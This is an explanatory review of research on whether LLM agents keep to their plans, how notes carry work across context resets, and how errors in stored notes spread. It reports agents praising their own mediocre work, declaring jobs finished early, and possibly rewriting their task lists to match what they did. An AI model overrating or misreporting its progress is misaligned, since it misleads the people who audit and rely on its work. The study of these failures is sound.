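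It is also unclear how the reminders helped. Compliance rose noticeably for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other models. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders bring the agent back from distractions such as exploring unrelated folders. If so, the compliance score would not reflect the improvement, because reading an irrelevant folder still counts as navigation.

A poor plan was worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini depended heavily on validation and solved far fewer problems when the plan left it out. Both GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase than with no plan. They seem to have taken the omission as guidance to skip that phase. In the billing conversion, a list that covers every module but omits the check on public functions could therefore make the agent less likely to check them than it would be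 with no list.

DeepSeek-R1's performance fell the most under the incomplete plans, but its results are weak evidence of how a bad plan affects an agent. In 349 cases without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format, repeatedly triggered errors and could not continue. The same happened in 413 cases when the plan only added a closing summary. These failures suggest that the model breaks down easily when its instructions change, whether or not the change makes the plan worse.

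Agents sometimes ignored changes to the plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often moved directly to patching and solved 196 problems instead of 191, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared only problems with stable results, which they had identified by running the standard plan three times. The benefit of reminders held up on these problems. The researchers also repeated the main comparisons on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where compliance was 13% lower on average, though only 31 problems were left after they excluded those that no model could solve.

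### Comparing the model's internal states

None of these logs shows whether the model is still using its plan when it chooses a particular action. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tried to measure this with a method they call replay pairing. It relies on hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes its input.

An agent starts an ALFWorld task, and before its second action the harness prompts it to write a step-by-step plan. The prompt and the reply, called the plan exchange, stay in the history. The researchers record the model's hidden states just before each later action. They then remove the plan exchange from the history, keep every action, observation and written thought, and run the model on this version to record its hidden states at the same points. They discard whatever the model writes during this replay, so both histories contain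 the same actions.

Cosine distance measures the difference between the two recordings. It is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Before the plan exchange, the distance was practically zero, as it should be for identical histories. For Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers, it was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 at the first action to 0.068 at the second.

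This measurement cannot show that the model forgets its plan after one action. At the first action, the plan exchange is the newest material in one history and missing from the other. By the second, both histories contain the same recent action and result, which would make the hidden states more alike even if the plan still mattered. The replay also uses a model that has never seen the plan exchange, not one that saw it and forgot it.

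Mehta and Datta name several other confounds. Besides the plan itself, the histories differ in length, token positions and conversation structure. The agent's later thoughts may also repeat parts of the plan, so the replay puts those parts back into the history that is supposed to lack them, especially with models that write long reasoning before each action. Removing the reasoning from only one history did not solve this, because the hidden states then differed before any plan existed. The confounds could make the measured effect too large or too small. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would need to replace the plan with filler of the same length, or with a shuffled or paraphrased version.

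In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the difference grew over the run instead of fading, reaching about 0.13 by the latest calls measured. The result comes from only 15 tasks, and the runs were longer than in the Llama experiment, so it doesn't show that reasoning models in general hold on to their plans for longer.

A more direct way to test whether a plan causes an agent's actions is to edit the plan and see whether the actions change to match. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one of an agent's reasoning steps with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule turns a written checklist or scoring rubric into a decision, so every edit has exactly one correct consequence. For the billing agent, a researcher could swap modules 3 and 5 in the list before the agent reaches them. If the agent still opened module 3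 before module 5, the list was probably not determining its choice. The test is harder to score for most of an agent's plan, because a step such as "check that no public function has changed" could reasonably be carried out in many ways.

### Keeping only the plan

Mehta and Datta also tested a harness that deletes old history but protects the plan. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies. With its full history, it succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When the harness kept only the standing instructions and the four most recent messages, success fell to 22.0%. The success rate was 20.7% when the harness also kept the plan exchange, and 24.7% when it added reminders, about six per run.

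A plan for a household task might include the step of putting the mug in the coffee machine, but not the fact that the agent has already searched three cupboards and found the mug in the fourth. That information is in the observations, which the harness deleted. The billing agent would have the same problem if it had its list but had lost the error message from the test it was trying to fix.

The results describe what happened in these runs but do not establish the size of the effect or its cause. The five attempts at each task are likely to resemble one another, so 150 runs provide less information than 150 independent trials. The researchers could not calculate a margin of error that accounts for this because they no longer had the results for individual tasks. The policies also left different amounts of text in the input, and deletion removed actions and observations along with the plan.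 The gap of 35 percentage points between full history and deletion is still hard to dismiss. The difference between 22.0% and 20.7% is only two runs, so it gives no reason to think that protecting a plan does harm.

In a separate experiment on 30 ALFWorld tasks, repeatedly inserting the plan text changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. This seems to conflict with the benefit of reminders in SWE-agent, but the experiments used different models, tasks and plans, any of which could explain the difference. Reminders may help more in coding than in short household chores because a coding run fills up with file contents and error messages that can lead the agent away from its task.

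### When leaving the plan makes sense

An agent that departs from its plan may be responding sensibly to what it has learned. GPT-5 mini lost little by skipping the reproduction step on easy bugs whose reports already described the problem. Some agents also solved problems without the standard plan that they had failed to solve with it. Liu and colleagues inspected the cases that held up across repeated runs. In these, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then wrote patch after patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have seen the solution in training. The researchers conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

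Some tasks require agents to replan. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 307 household tasks in which the agent learns of constraints from the user and the environment only as it works. An agent that kept to its original plan could break a constraint it learned of later.

The need to adapt does not explain every failure to plan ahead, however. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used 50 tasks in which actions always have predictable effects and the agent can look up all the rules at the start. A formal model of each task, hidden from the agent, determined whether each action was allowed. When a language model had to write a complete plan before acting, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step, every language model did worse, and none solved more than 40%.

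An agent in the step-by-step version could have written a complete plan and carried it out, which would have worked at least as well as having the same model plan in advance. But the agents acted to change the state far more often than they checked it, and most failed runs ended when an agent attempted an action that was not allowed. Nothing unexpected had happened that would justify improvising. The study did not record whether the agents had plans, so it is evidence about the effects of acting without a sound plan, not about whether agents follow the plans they have.

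Even the best configuration, at 78%, produced plans that would fail if an agent followed them exactly. Reading a plan doesn't help much in spotting these failures. In the ALFWorld runs by Oota and colleagues, a judge model rated DeepSeek's unenforced plans 2.84 out of 3 on average, but the agent succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. Across all forms, the rating was almost unrelated to success.

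Measures of plan-following differ in how they treat revisions. For example, the billing agent might discover that module 19 has to come before module 16, update its list and convert the modules in the new order.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the revised order |
|---|---|---|
| Structure check by Oota and colleagues | Actions with the plan as first declared | Plan not kept |
| Adherence rating by Oota and colleagues | Actions with the current plan, after any explicit revision | No penalty |
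| Compliance score by Liu and colleagues | First appearance of each broad phase with the planned order | Change not visible, if conversion counts as one phase |
| Replay pairing by Mehta and Datta | Hidden states with and without the original plan exchange | No verdict on the actions |

The structure check is strict even for sequential plans, which agents may revise by definition. In every run of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek chose a sequential plan for at least 107, and it kept the declared structure in about 30% of those cases. Some of the other 70% were probably legitimate revisions, so the overall ALFWorld figures may overstate how often agents disregard their plans.

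Allowing revisions creates the opposite problem. Under the sequential harness, all three models completed 100% of their planned steps on ALFWorld, because the harness could rewrite the remaining steps after each result. An agent that edits its list to match what it has just done would also score 100%, which matters to anyone who uses the list to audit the work. A fair measure would therefore have to consider when the agent changed the plan and which findings justified the change. It would also have to treat the user's constraint separately from the steps, since only the user can change it.

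## How notes carry work into a new context window or session

The second session of the billing conversion starts with only the code, the plan file and whatever else the harness loads. How well the agent continues the work depends on what the notes contain and how much other material the harness restores along with them.

### A new window with only the notes

The simplest handover keeps the notes and drops the rest of the history. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions about whole books. The longest book had 2.5 million tokens and the agent's window held at most 20,000, so the agent searched the text and read only the passages it needed. It could call a note tool at any point to record its findings, mistakes and next steps. When the window filled up, or the agent asked for a restart, the harness opened a new window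 containing only the question, the tool instructions and the saved notes.

A variant called context folding also keeps everything the agent did after its latest note. Suppose the billing agent writes a note after module 3, and its window fills halfway through module 4. With folding, it still has its recent edits and the last error message, whereas with only its notes it would know that three modules are finished but have to work out from the code how far it got with the fourth.

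On 4,708 test questions, the agent was right 66.27% of the time with folding and 65.36% with only its notes, a difference of about 43 questions. It also used fewer tokens with folding, 14,300 per question instead of 15,000, presumably because it repeated less work. The accuracy gap is small enough that it could be chance, but the effect could also be larger in runs that needed a handover, which most probably didn't. The agent averaged about 0.15 restarts per run early in the main stage of training, and only slightly more later. If one run in five reached a second window, an overall gap of 0.9 points would mean a gap of about 4.5 points in those runs.

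Being able to continue past the first window made a bigger difference. The table compares agents that had to stop after one window with agents that could continue into another with their notes and recent turns.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | One window only | Further windows, with folding |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.6% | 32.6% |
| Trained on example runs | 34.4% | 46.6% |
| Trained on examples, then by reinforcement learning | 58.6% | 66.9% |

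These gains combine the effects of the notes and of having more room to work. Testing an agent that starts its second window without notes would help separate the two. The untrained model comes close to that case, since it usually recorded nothing useful before its window filled, and it gained only three points. But it also rarely filled its window, so it had few chances to benefit.

### Getting a model to write notes

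Models do not always write notes when a harness lets them. GPT-5.5 wrote none in 337 test runs, although its instructions described the note tool. Untrained Qwen3-8B tended to write the same note several times in a row.

Zhang and colleagues counted a run's notes as valid only if they met several rules. Every window except the last had to contain at least one note, and the whole run had to contain fewer than five. No note could be the first action in a window or come straight after another note, and no two could share more than 80% of their wording. None of 12,000 trial runs by GLM-5.3, a model about 100 times the size of Qwen3-8B, met all the rules. The rules concern only the form of the notes, so a run could meet them all and still omit information needed in the next window.

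To teach Qwen3-8B to take notes, the researchers collected about 6,000 runs by GLM-5.3, nearly all of them successful, then had GLM-5.3 add notes to them at suitable points. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these runs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-8B attempted questions itself and received a reward for correct answers and a bonus for valid notes. This training gave every part of a run the same credit, so a correct answer in the third window also reinforced the notes in the first.

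With folding, the model scored 66.3% after both stages of training, compared with 42.4% after imitation alone and 57.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Without imitation first, it almost stopped restarting its window within the first 20 training steps. It had produced so few useful notes that the reward had little to strengthen.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to manage its context together with the harness and the task, and that neither prompting nor a larger model will produce this skill. Their results for the larger models support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1% in their harness, mainly because it gave its answer in the required format in just 21.4% of runs. Corrected for format, it scored 57.1%, about the same as the 56.7% it scored with the book in its context window. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3%, slightly more than the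 best trained version of Qwen3-8B at 67.8%, even though its notes were almost never valid.

Strong models may need notes less on this task. A question about a book has a short answer, and an agent that loses its findings can search the book again. Starting again is harder for an agent that loses track of a half-finished change to a program, because it has already altered the files. The trained model had a clearer advantage in cost, answering the whole test set for $48, compared with $448 for GLM-5.3.

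The notes also gave the agent points to return to. If it had written four notes and had little confidence in its answer, the harness sent it back to just after the second note to try another route. The next retry began just after the first note, and any further retry began from scratch. Retries added only one percentage point to the fully trained model's accuracy and accounted for 43% of its tokens. Many wrong answers were never retried because the model was confident in them.

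### One number carried from a workbook to a report

A note can be as short as a single number. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng, describes agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. In its example, an agent reads the total of overdue invoices in a spreadsheet and later has to put it in a report. The harness shows the model only a limited number of recent screenshots, so the spreadsheet may no longer be visible when the agent writes the report. So the agent saves the total with a note tool, and the harness can show it the note again at later steps.

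The harness stores these notes separately from its summary of the history. The harness writes a summary when the input is getting too long, whereas the agent writes a note when it finds something it expects to use again. NorthCUA's notes can hold facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions and checkpoints. A new note can replace an old one. For example, if someone adds an invoice to the spreadsheet before the report is finished, the agent has to reread the spreadsheet and replace its note of the total, or the report will contain the old total.

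In the same example, the agent has to export the report as a PDF, and the summary marks the export as pending until there is evidence that the file exists. The summariser's instructions distinguish an export command from an observed file as evidence of progress. A progress note for the billing program could make the same distinction, since "ran the converter on module 7" and "module 7 passes its tests" leave the next session with different amounts of work. The invoice example uses invented screens to explain the mechanism and does not measure how much the notes help.

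### Anthropic's files for a series of sessions

An agent building a large program needs more than a few saved facts. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a set of files meant to help an agent build a whole application over many sessions. The company's engineers had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a clone of the claude.ai website and seen it fail in two ways. Often the agent attempted too much at once and filled its context window in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written code with no explanation and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the application already existed and declare the job finished.

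Compaction did not prevent the first failure, because the summary did not always include clear instructions for what to do next. To address this, Anthropic gave the first session a different prompt from the rest. In that session, an "initializer agent" writes a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the application. It also makes a first commit in Git, a system that records successive versions of the code. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it. The initializer marked them all as failing, so a later agent inclined to stop early would see a long list of features that did not work yet.

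The feature list is in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. An entry for the billing program might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "get_total works as it did before conversion",
  "steps": [
    "Call get_total with a customer and a month",
    "Compare the result with the saved result from Python 2",
    "Repeat for a customer with no invoices"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

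According to Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, the engineers chose JSON because their models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text with headings. An agent can still overwrite the file, since the format does not lock it. Each session after the first follows the same procedure:

1. Find the working folder and read the progress record.
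2. Run the start-up script and a quick test to confirm that the application works.
3. Choose one feature that does not yet pass.
4. Build it, and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, start another session with a new window.

The one-feature limit is meant to keep an agent from leaving several features half-finished, and the quick test may reveal damage from the previous session before the agent builds on it. But the procedure directs the agent to features not marked as passing, so if a feature passed in session 1 and broke in session 4, the agent will notice only if the quick test covers that feature. The same is true of a feature that an agent wrongly marked as passing.

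Prabaker and Wilson report that people and Claude Code can continue an agent's work from a timestamped work log and a general description of the repository (the folder that holds the project's code) and its file structure. The log records what the agent tried, which bug turned up, what fix it applied and whether the fix worked.

All of this comes from the harness's developers. Their account of the two failures is useful because they had watched many runs, but it does not show how much each file contributes. The progress file might matter a lot, or an agent with only the Git history and the feature list might do just as well.

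### Separate agents for planning, building and checking

In March 2026, Anthropic described a revised harness with three agents, built partly because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Better notes could not solve this problem, and an agent that overrates its work will hand over an optimistic progress record.

The first agent, the planner, turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The engineer who designed the harness told it to describe the product and leave out technical detail, because a wrong detail could spread into everything built afterwards. Wilson says the initializer in the earlier harness could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

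The second agent, the generator, builds one feature at a time. The third, the evaluator, clicks through the running application as a user would and checks it against a set of criteria. If the result falls below the threshold on any criterion, the generator has to revise it. Before each round of building, the two agents agree on what the generator will build and how the evaluator will test it. One agent writes a proposal in a file, and the other replies in the same file or a new one. For a level editor in a game-making program, the agreement listed 27 criteria.

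The files in this harness therefore carry information between agents with separate context windows, even when no session has ended. The evaluator does not see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson say that the team tried sharing that reasoning but preferred a structured handover, because the evaluator could pick up the generator's mistaken confidence along with it.

Anthropic's post contains one comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once in the three-agent harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment. Prabaker and Wilson put the harness run at about six hours and $200. In the single agent's game, characters appeared but did not respond to the keyboard. In the harness's version, the engineer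 could move a character and play, though he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over.

This is one pair of runs, judged by the engineer who built the harness. The runs also differed in too many ways to show what the files contributed. The harness run had a longer specification, an evaluator, a guide to visual design and more than 20 times the budget. The result provides almost no evidence about handing work from one session to the next, because the builder worked in one continuous session with compaction. The engineer had found that Opus 4.5 no longer needed fresh windows.

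Anthropic then removed parts of the harness to see which ones still mattered. With Opus 4.6, the generator worked on a music program for more than two hours without dividing the job into rounds, and the evaluator checked the program only after it was built. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. Without the planner, the generator began building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator was also still useful, because it found that the music program's recording button switched on and off but captured no sound. A list of finished features could easily have included recording anyway.

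According to Anthropic's post, Opus 4.5 no longer needed fresh context windows, but Prabaker says in the talk that models stopped rushing near the context limit only with Opus 4.6. Wilson recommends testing the particular job to decide whether to use resets. Even without resets, the team keeps its criteria and shared state in files, because compaction summaries can drift.

### Plans that a newcomer can carry out

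OpenAI calls plans that follow its template ExecPlans. The writer must repeat every assumption that a step relies on and avoid phrases such as "as defined previously", so that a newcomer can take over the work using the plan. The writer also gives each file's full path within the repository, and lists each command with the folder to run it in and the expected output. If a step is half-finished, the writer must split it into two entries, one for what is done and one for what remains.

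The billing plan in its current form would fail this standard. Its note on module 6 says only that the module returns dates as text and that module 19 "probably relies on this". Rewritten to OpenAI's rules, the note might read:

```
Module 6 (billing/module_06.py) returns dates as text, such as
"2026-03-01". Module 19 (billing/module_19.py) may rely on this.
To find out, run this from the top folder of the repository:

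    grep -n "module_06" billing/module_19.py

The command prints each line of module 19 that mentions module 6.
Read the code around those lines. If it handles the dates as text,
leave module 6 as it is and record that in the decision log.
The command changes nothing, so it is safe to repeat.
```

With the longer version, the next agent knows how to check instead of guessing. The last line follows another of OpenAI's rules, that steps should be safe to run more than once. An agent that inherits a plan may not know whether the previous session ran a particular command before it stopped. If the command adds a column to a database, running it again could cause an error or damage the data, so the plan has to include instructions for checking and recovering.

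OpenAI also wants plans to define success by what a person can see the program do. For example, "an invoice for a French customer shows the total in euros" is a result someone can check, unlike "added a currency setting", which only describes a change to the code. This guards against code that fits the wording of a plan but does nothing useful. The plan also has to include evidence, such as short test output, so the next reader doesn't have to take the writer's word for it.

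These rules make plans long, and a long plan takes up part of every context window it is loaded into. When an agent changes a decision, it has to update every section that mentions the old one, and it may miss one. OpenAI doesn't compare runs with and without such a plan, or full plans with short ones. Its evidence is the run of more than seven hours, but a run's length doesn't show whether it succeeded.

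### Experiments with standing repository files

There are better experiments on AGENTS.md, a file in many repositories that coding agents read at the start of every task. It typically describes how the code is organised, which commands run the tests and which conventions to follow. OpenAI uses it to tell Codex when to write an ExecPlan. Unlike a progress file, it stays much the same from one job to the next.

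Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how such files affect several coding agents. They had models write files for popular repositories in SWE-bench, the source of SWE-Bench Verified. They also collected new tasks from repositories whose developers had already written their own files.

| File | Success compared with no file | Cost compared with no file |
|---|---|---|
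| Written by a model | About 3% lower on average | Roughly a fifth higher |
| Written by the developers | About 4% higher on average | Up to about a fifth higher |

The differences in success are small, and the finding that cost rose is more reliable. The agents generally followed the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more of the code, but much of that work did not help solve the problem. The researchers advise developers to include only the requirements an agent needs.

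Khatri (July 2026) tested context files with an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what changes. In 288 runs, the files had no measurable effect on correctness, but an experiment of that size could easily miss a small effect. If half the runs had a file and about half of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 12 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with both the small benefit and the small harm in the larger study, though it counts against a large effect.

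Neither experiment tested a handover between sessions. Each task began with a clean repository and a new problem, so the agent had no earlier work to continue.

### Memory tools in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, comes closer to the situation notes are meant for by having agents run a simulated vending machine business for months. The agent orders stock, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, and in the standard set-up the model sees only the latest 30,000. The agent can save information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a searchable database.

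The better models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents forgot orders they had placed or assumed that goods still in transit had arrived. Others became caught up in an imagined crisis and stopped running the business. These failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson concluded that running out of memory was probably not the cause.

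Every model had the same memory tools, however, so the scores don't measure how much the tools helped. The same is true of *Vending-Bench 2*, a successor from late 2025 that scores the agent on its bank balance after a simulated year of running the business. Newer models have earned far more than the early ones, but comparing them doesn't show whether they take better notes or just make better decisions.

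### Why a progress record may be worth more than general advice

Progress files may still help despite the weak results for AGENTS.md files, because the two give an agent different information. General advice about a repository mostly repeats what the agent could learn by reading the code and its documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the other documentation from the repositories, the model-written AGENTS.md files did improve results, which suggests that duplication was one reason they had not helped before.

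Some parts of a progress record are harder to replace. Suppose that in session 2 the agent tries to convert module 9 with an automatic tool, finds that the tool corrupts customer names, and undoes the change, leaving the code as it was. Unless the agent writes down what happened, it may try the same tool again in session 3 and not notice the damage. The work log that Prabaker and Wilson describe is meant to prevent this by recording failed approaches as well as finished work.

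Other parts of the same file add little. The next agent could run the tests to confirm that modules 1 to 6 are finished, and check the Git history to see who changed what. Recording these facts saves a few minutes, which may be worthwhile at the start of every session, but losing them would do no lasting harm.

The agent also receives general advice whether or not it is relevant. A rule to run the full test suite after every change may be sensible for a major conversion but wasteful for correcting a spelling mistake. A progress file describes only the current job, so more of it is likely to be relevant to the next action. But it goes out of date with every edit, while a description of the folder structure may stay correct for months.

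Researchers could measure the difference by saving a copy of the billing repository at the end of session 3 and starting session 4 from it many times. Some runs would get the progress file, some a general description of the repository, some both and some neither. Besides the final success rate, the researchers would need to count repeated attempts, rediscovered facts and the tokens used before the first useful edit, because an agent with no notes might reach the same result after repeating two hours of work.

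They would also have to check the user's constraint separately. Without it, the agent could rename get_total, update every call to it in the repository and see all the tests pass.

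## How errors in an agent's notes multiply

The plan file for the billing conversion notes that module 6 returns dates as text and that module 19 "probably relies on this". Suppose that guess is wrong, and module 19 gets proper date values from the database. In session 3, the agent reads the note, treats it as settled and rewrites module 19 to handle text. The tests still pass because none of them covers dates in that module. The agent then adds a line to the file: "Module 19 uses text dates, to match module 6." In session 4, it sees two modules that use text dates, writes a general rule that the program passes all dates as text, and converts modules 21 to 27 accordingly.

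The code now uses text dates, which supports the rule, but the agent created that evidence by following its own guess. Deleting the original note at this point would still leave the line from session 3, the general rule and the changed code.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two effects. Propagation is the effect of a stored error on later behaviour, as when the agent rewrites module 19 because of the note. Reproduction occurs when the error influences a new note, such as the general rule about dates. The agent can reproduce the error without seeing the original note, by drawing the same false conclusion from a record of what it did while following that note.

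If an error only propagates, deleting the note stops it from affecting further work, although the damage already done still needs fixing. If the agent has also reproduced the error in new notes, those notes can keep spreading it after the original is deleted.

### Where the first error comes from

An agent can write a misleading note even when it has observed everything correctly. For example, a network problem might interrupt the billing program's tests once, and the agent might record that the test suite is unreliable and best avoided. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often such lessons change a later decision.

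The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a routine job, such as sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools for it. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a system that turns an agent's successes and failures into reusable advice. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next.

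One failure should hardly affect this choice, since it lowers the success rate of a tool that worked in 270 of 300 runs from 90% to 89.7%. But across 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson from the failure, and only 0.4% of the time when it had an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. All these sessions had the same log and the same report of the failure, so the difference came from the lesson. When the session was told that the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson had no such effect, and the session picked the worse tool just 0.2% of the time.

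Not all of those choices were clear mistakes, because in half of the situations an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. The lesson's effect in those situations was 18.1 percentage points. It was 4.2 points in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed the effect, which reached 35 points in one case. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was below 10 points. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on the next choice.

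The experiment is large, with about 90,000 answers, but it covers only the first step in the loop. In each session, the agent read one lesson once and named a tool without running it. Nakayashiki did not test whether the agent would then write a second misleading lesson from the result.

### Plausible errors do more harm than nonsense

A note can also be false because the text it summarises is false. In *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and rewrote its memory every night from the day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou altered some of the messages. In one set of runs, a model changed details to plausible wrong ones or replaced a message with one the same speaker had sent on an earlier day. In another set, the altered messages contained passages or scattered words from *Moby-Dick*.

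After the tenth night, the agent answered questions about the conversations using only its memory. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly, averaged over three conversation histories with 84 answerable questions each.

| Messages altered | Plausible wrong details | Text from *Moby-Dick* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

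With only three histories, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The fall from 76% to 60% is clearer, and text from *Moby-Dick* at the same rate had no such effect. The model recognised the random text and left it out. In one run that Zou inspected, the memory contained 112 remarks about corrupted content and nothing from the novel, although the instructions had not mentioned corruption. In a run with wrong details, the memory contained one such remark.

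Correct information elsewhere in the transcript gave surprisingly little protection against plausible errors. For some questions, the answer appeared in several messages, and at least one copy stayed intact when others were altered. When 40% of messages were altered, the agent answered 79% of these questions correctly if the altered copies were random text, but only 40% if they contained plausible wrong details. It scored 75% when no messages were altered. The model had both the true and false versions available while writing its notes, and it often stored the false one as fact.

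Zou added these errors deliberately and altered 40% of all messages, far more than one would expect in ordinary use. The experiment therefore helps show which errors get through, but not how many there usually are. The agent would probably notice a garbled line in the billing file, but it would not notice "Module 16 relies on this" where the file should say "module 19".

### What an agent can no longer check after a reset

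An agent that has just read a false note may still have material in its context window that contradicts the note. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that material disappears. The paper's system, CORAL, gives an agent two extra tools. One saves the agent's plan and the facts it has verified, and the other clears the conversation and restarts the agent with only its instructions, the question and those saved notes.

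The researchers took successful runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that mostly require several steps of web research, and altered the saved notes by hand at different points.

| What they altered | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The plan, just after the agent had saved it | Adopted the altered plan without objection and followed it to the end |
| A verified fact, several steps after the agent had established it | Often noticed the inconsistency, but not reliably |
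| A fact saved before a reset, once the reset had cleared the evidence | Never recovered |

Zhu and colleagues explain the last two results by what was left in the conversation. Until a reset removes them, the search results that established a fact are still there, so the agent can compare its note with them. They explain the first result by saying that the agent had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan. However, the agent's own call to the saving tool, with the plan as originally worded, should still have been in its history. If so, the agent could have spotted the change but did not.

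The paper gives no counts for any of these outcomes, so "never" could refer to a handful of cases. Its claim that errors after a reset are undetectable in principle is also too strong. The agent could not find the contradiction by reasoning from its notes alone, but it could have used its search tool to look the fact up again. It had no reason to, because nothing in the note suggested an error.

Every new session of the billing conversion begins with this kind of reset. The agent in session 2 cannot see how session 1 learned that module 6 returns dates as text, but it can open the module and check. It cannot check a note like "the tests failed because the server was down" if nobody saved the error message. A false note like this can last for the rest of the job unless something goes visibly wrong.

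### Errors that survive while the agent can still see the correction

An agent may not use evidence even when it is in view. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that rewrite a summary of their progress after every action. The model produces each new summary from the previous one, the last action and the latest observation, so a false claim in one summary is part of the input for the next.

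Suppose the summary for the billing job wrongly lists module 12 as tested. The next observation is only about module 13, so nothing prompts the model to change the entry for module 12, and it copies the entry. After ten updates, ten summaries in a row have listed module 12 as tested, which looks like steady agreement even though all ten depend on the same mistake.

Choi and colleagues use the term self-consistency bias for when false claims already in the incoming summary persist. They followed individual claims through one run of their baseline agent and found false ones that persisted even though later observations corrected them. They distinguish this from a false claim coming back after the agent has corrected it, and from one dropping out of the summary without any correction, which may only mean that the summary got shorter. An update that throws away most of its history also removes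 errors this way, along with true facts that the agent needs. So they argue that anyone measuring how many errors survive should also measure how many correct facts do.

A single run shows that this happens, but not how often. The paper's larger experiments compare ways of training the model that writes the summaries, on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Training that included predicting a reward-related label gave the best task results. It is unknown whether this training also reduced the number of persistent errors, because the analysis of individual claims covered only the baseline.

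### Storing conclusions or only what happened

All of these errors involve the model judging what to record. An agent could avoid some of them by storing only its actions, its observations and whether it succeeded. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with storing conclusions such as rules, summaries and skills.

The researchers used three models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) and three simulated environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a shopping website called WebShop. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. They then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They also built a version called Anti-Persistence that stores only records. For each new task, it either uses relevant records directly or has the model write advice based on them, and it discards that advice when the task ends.

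| What the agent keeps | Average success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Conclusions only | 49.0% |
| Records and conclusions | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

Adding conclusions to the records lowered average success by about four percentage points. This may be because some conclusions were false, or because conclusions pushed useful records out of the limited space that both kinds of memory shared in the model's input.

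A narrower comparison gave both groups the same kind of advice and varied only whether the agent stored it afterwards. Discarding it gave better results in all four cases. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. Keeping the advice hurt Qwen3-Coder-Next much less on the same tasks, lowering its success rate from 96.0% to 92.7%. On WebShop, Llama did 12 points worse and Qwen seven points worse when they kept the advice.

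These results are good evidence that stored conclusions can do harm in these environments, but they don't distinguish propagation from reproduction. An agent could do worse just by reusing the same bad advice many times.

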